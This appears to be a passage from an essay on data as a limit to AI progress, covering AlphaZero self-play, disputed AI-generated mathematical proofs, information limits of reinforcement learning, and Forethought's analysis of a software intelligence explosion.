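Patel also points out that models with published parameters lag the best private ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its maker's training methods that way, so data must account for most of the recent progress. This argument is weaker than his evidence about experts, because if a better training method improved the original model's answers, a competitor who trained on those answers would benefit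 without knowing the method.

The kind of expert work also matters. A model that imitates a banker's spreadsheet learns the banker's method, but a model given a program and a set of tests by an engineer may pass the tests in a way the engineer never considered. Patel's evidence shows that people still choose most of the subjects and decide what counts as a good answer. It does not show that their own skill limits what a model can learn, at least where a checker can recognise a better answer than theirs.

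### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without using any human games. The developers gave it the rules and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to search through hundreds of possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network's estimates to better match the moves that the search rated best and the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and this cycle repeats over millions of games.

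DeepMind had compared this kind of learning with imitation in its work on AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. A network trained on experts' games had a lower loss when predicting the experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training.

In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn some of what AlphaZero had found. They searched its network for patterns that separated the continuations it chose from those it rejected, and kept the patterns that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that matched AlphaZero's own games better than human ones. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions. The study had few players and no comparison group, so practice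 may explain some of the improvement. But AlphaZero's playing strength is beyond doubt, and at least some of its ideas seem to have been new to the world's best players.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should generally learn from the results of its own actions. They think human data are reaching their limits in fields such as mathematics and programming, because developers have already used most of the good material and new insights lie outside it. They propose systems that would act over months or years and learn from measurements such as a user's heart rate, exam marks or carbon dioxide levels. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program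 that checked them.

Silver and Sutton's proposal fits games and formal proofs much better than health advice. AlphaZero had exact rules, a clear winner, and practice games that needed only electricity. A health assistant has to wait weeks to see whether its advice worked, cannot go back and try different advice on the same patient, and could lower a resting heart rate in ways that harm the patient. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count, which would help but would bring human judgement back into training.

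### The new mathematics

A program can check a mathematical proof, although mathematics has no opponent to beat. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55 per cent on a basic arithmetic test, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, and later followed it with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize.

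A month later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger collection from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model around 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so it published manuscripts on roughly one in eleven.

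Checking such a collection takes far longer than producing it. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Techno-Science reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722. The figures are compatible, since 42 per cent of the 372 main results is about 156. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about those without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

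A Lean proof can be sound without proving what its readers think it proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the written proof. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions. Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that in October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only located existing papers.

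The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, shows how much the exact statement can matter. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics, which is part of another million-dollar problem. Five physicists confirmed in November that the Lean code matched the claim as they understood it. But they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the official problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof without further results, which OpenAI has not supplied.

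Later in November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Three independent programs have checked Anthropic's proof, but there is no public record of a full review by mathematicians, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

Even if many of the claims fail, the surviving results will meet the strong reading better than anything from the text-only experiments, because nobody had the answers and others can check them. They are weaker evidence that more data produced the ability. OpenAI has not released the model, and the details it shared with the October collection cover how it used the model and how much computing each result took. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's statement that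 the model solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", but the statement does not separate the stages of training.

Human work also went into the proofs. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban might have completed the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem and expects it to take much longer. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

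### What reinforcement learning takes from pretraining

A model can learn from a checker only when some of its attempts succeed. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a batch of 64 attempts includes at least one success 47 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a million, about one batch in 16,000 does. When every attempt in a batch fails, they all get the same score, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

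A language model could not start reinforcement learning from random parameters, as AlphaZero did. If it chose among 100,000 tokens at random, it would write a particular 20-token answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. But in chess, some games of random legal moves have a winner. Pretraining makes a language model's first successes possible by teaching it what a proof looks like and which methods people have used.

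Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Models trained this way beat the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models solved more problems when each had hundreds, so the training seemed to have narrowed the range of methods. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia responded by training a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

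In another 2025 experiment, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded models at random. A mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family still gained 21 points on a standard test, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Other families of models gained little or nothing. The random rewards probably brought out habits that Qwen had picked up in pretraining, such as reasoning in computer code. So a model's improvement after reinforcement learning doesn't always come from the checker's feedback.

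### One bit for a long attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning gains very little information for the computing it uses. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits, where p is the chance of success. That is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely, and 0.08 bits when success has a 1 per cent chance. If the attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most one ten-thousandth of a bit for each token it writes. In pretraining, Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats means that each token of text carried about 2.8 bits that the model had not predicted, or 28,000 times as much. Ord puts the general difference at between a thousand and a million times, and it widens as tasks get longer. An attempt at a week's research might use millions of tokens before anyone can say whether it succeeded.

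The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, since most of those 2.8 bits reflect arbitrary wording that no model could predict. Counting only the avoidable part of Chinchilla's loss reduces the factor from 28,000 to about 2,000. The verdict in reinforcement learning also concerns the ability the developer wants, while a web page may teach a model something irrelevant, such as a shop's opening hours.

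How much the shortage of information matters depends on what the model has to learn. In 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that reinforcement learning worked just as well when they trained only a tiny set of added parameters and left the rest fixed, which fits Ord's view that it supplies little information. A few bits can be enough to make a model check its work or try a second method, but they can't teach it the side effects of 10,000 drugs. The shortage is less of an obstacle in mathematics, because a theorem follows from axioms that the model has already read.

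### Could AI researchers remove the shortage?

Forethought's essay examines whether a lack of data would stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster, without much new hardware. The essay distinguishes three shortages: a developer may lack quantity (more examples of a kind it already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills), or coverage (any examples of some skill, such as running a particular machine in a factory).

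Forethought is least worried about the quantity of data, since researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Quality is a harder problem, because human examples are only as good as the best people can produce. Developers can get closer to that level by filtering text and hiring experts. To go beyond it, AI systems have to produce better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems that are easier to check than to solve. Forethought expects the need for better data to slow every stage by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if three successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months.

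This holds only if the handicap stays constant. If it doubled with each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4, each generation would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought does not measure how the difficulty changes above the ceiling. It notes that data in many fields have been approaching the ceiling for some time, and that the effect is probably small if progress in those fields has not slowed.

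The shortage of coverage would affect AI research itself. Current models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all chatbots, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If an AI system invents a replacement, few descriptions of it will exist at first, and a system that needs many examples to learn will use it badly. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". AI systems could write the missing tutorials, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

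Forethought suggests that AI researchers could overcome all of these shortages by finding a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. With such an algorithm, a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of job experience, enough to automate the job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion.

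The weakest step is the assumption that faster software progress would lead to that algorithm. The human brain is proof that efficient learning is possible, but not that a search inside a data centre would discover how to do it. The forecasts extrapolate a trend in which developers reach the same performance with less computing power, and Forethought concedes that much of this trend may come from better data. It also says it is unclear how much, if at all, the sample efficiency of language models has improved, and its author is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people. The hope rests partly on other routes, such as better learning within a conversation, synthetic practice, or an approach nobody has thought of yet.

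The largest measured data saving in the experiments on small datasets was about fivefold. Patel's gap for driving is at least a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, so closing it would take four to six further improvements of that size, with their gains multiplying in full. But experiments with 100 million tokens need little compute, and automated researchers could run huge numbers of them. They would still have to find out which gains hold on larger datasets.

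Forethought also argues that an efficient algorithm developed on digital tasks would work on physical ones, because learning algorithms generalise much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's method mastered three games, and the Transformer, designed for text, also handles images and sound. These examples show that one method can learn many subjects, but AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games and Transformers need large datasets in each field. Efficiency may be harder to transfer, since even among Atari games, EfficientZero V2 learned some quickly and others hardly at all.

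Forethought replies that developers would test each algorithm on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, and keep only those that transfer. The plan is sensible, but the physical tests would run in real time. If the resulting algorithm still needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, it would learn as much from the thousand workers' recordings as one person learns in four months of training.
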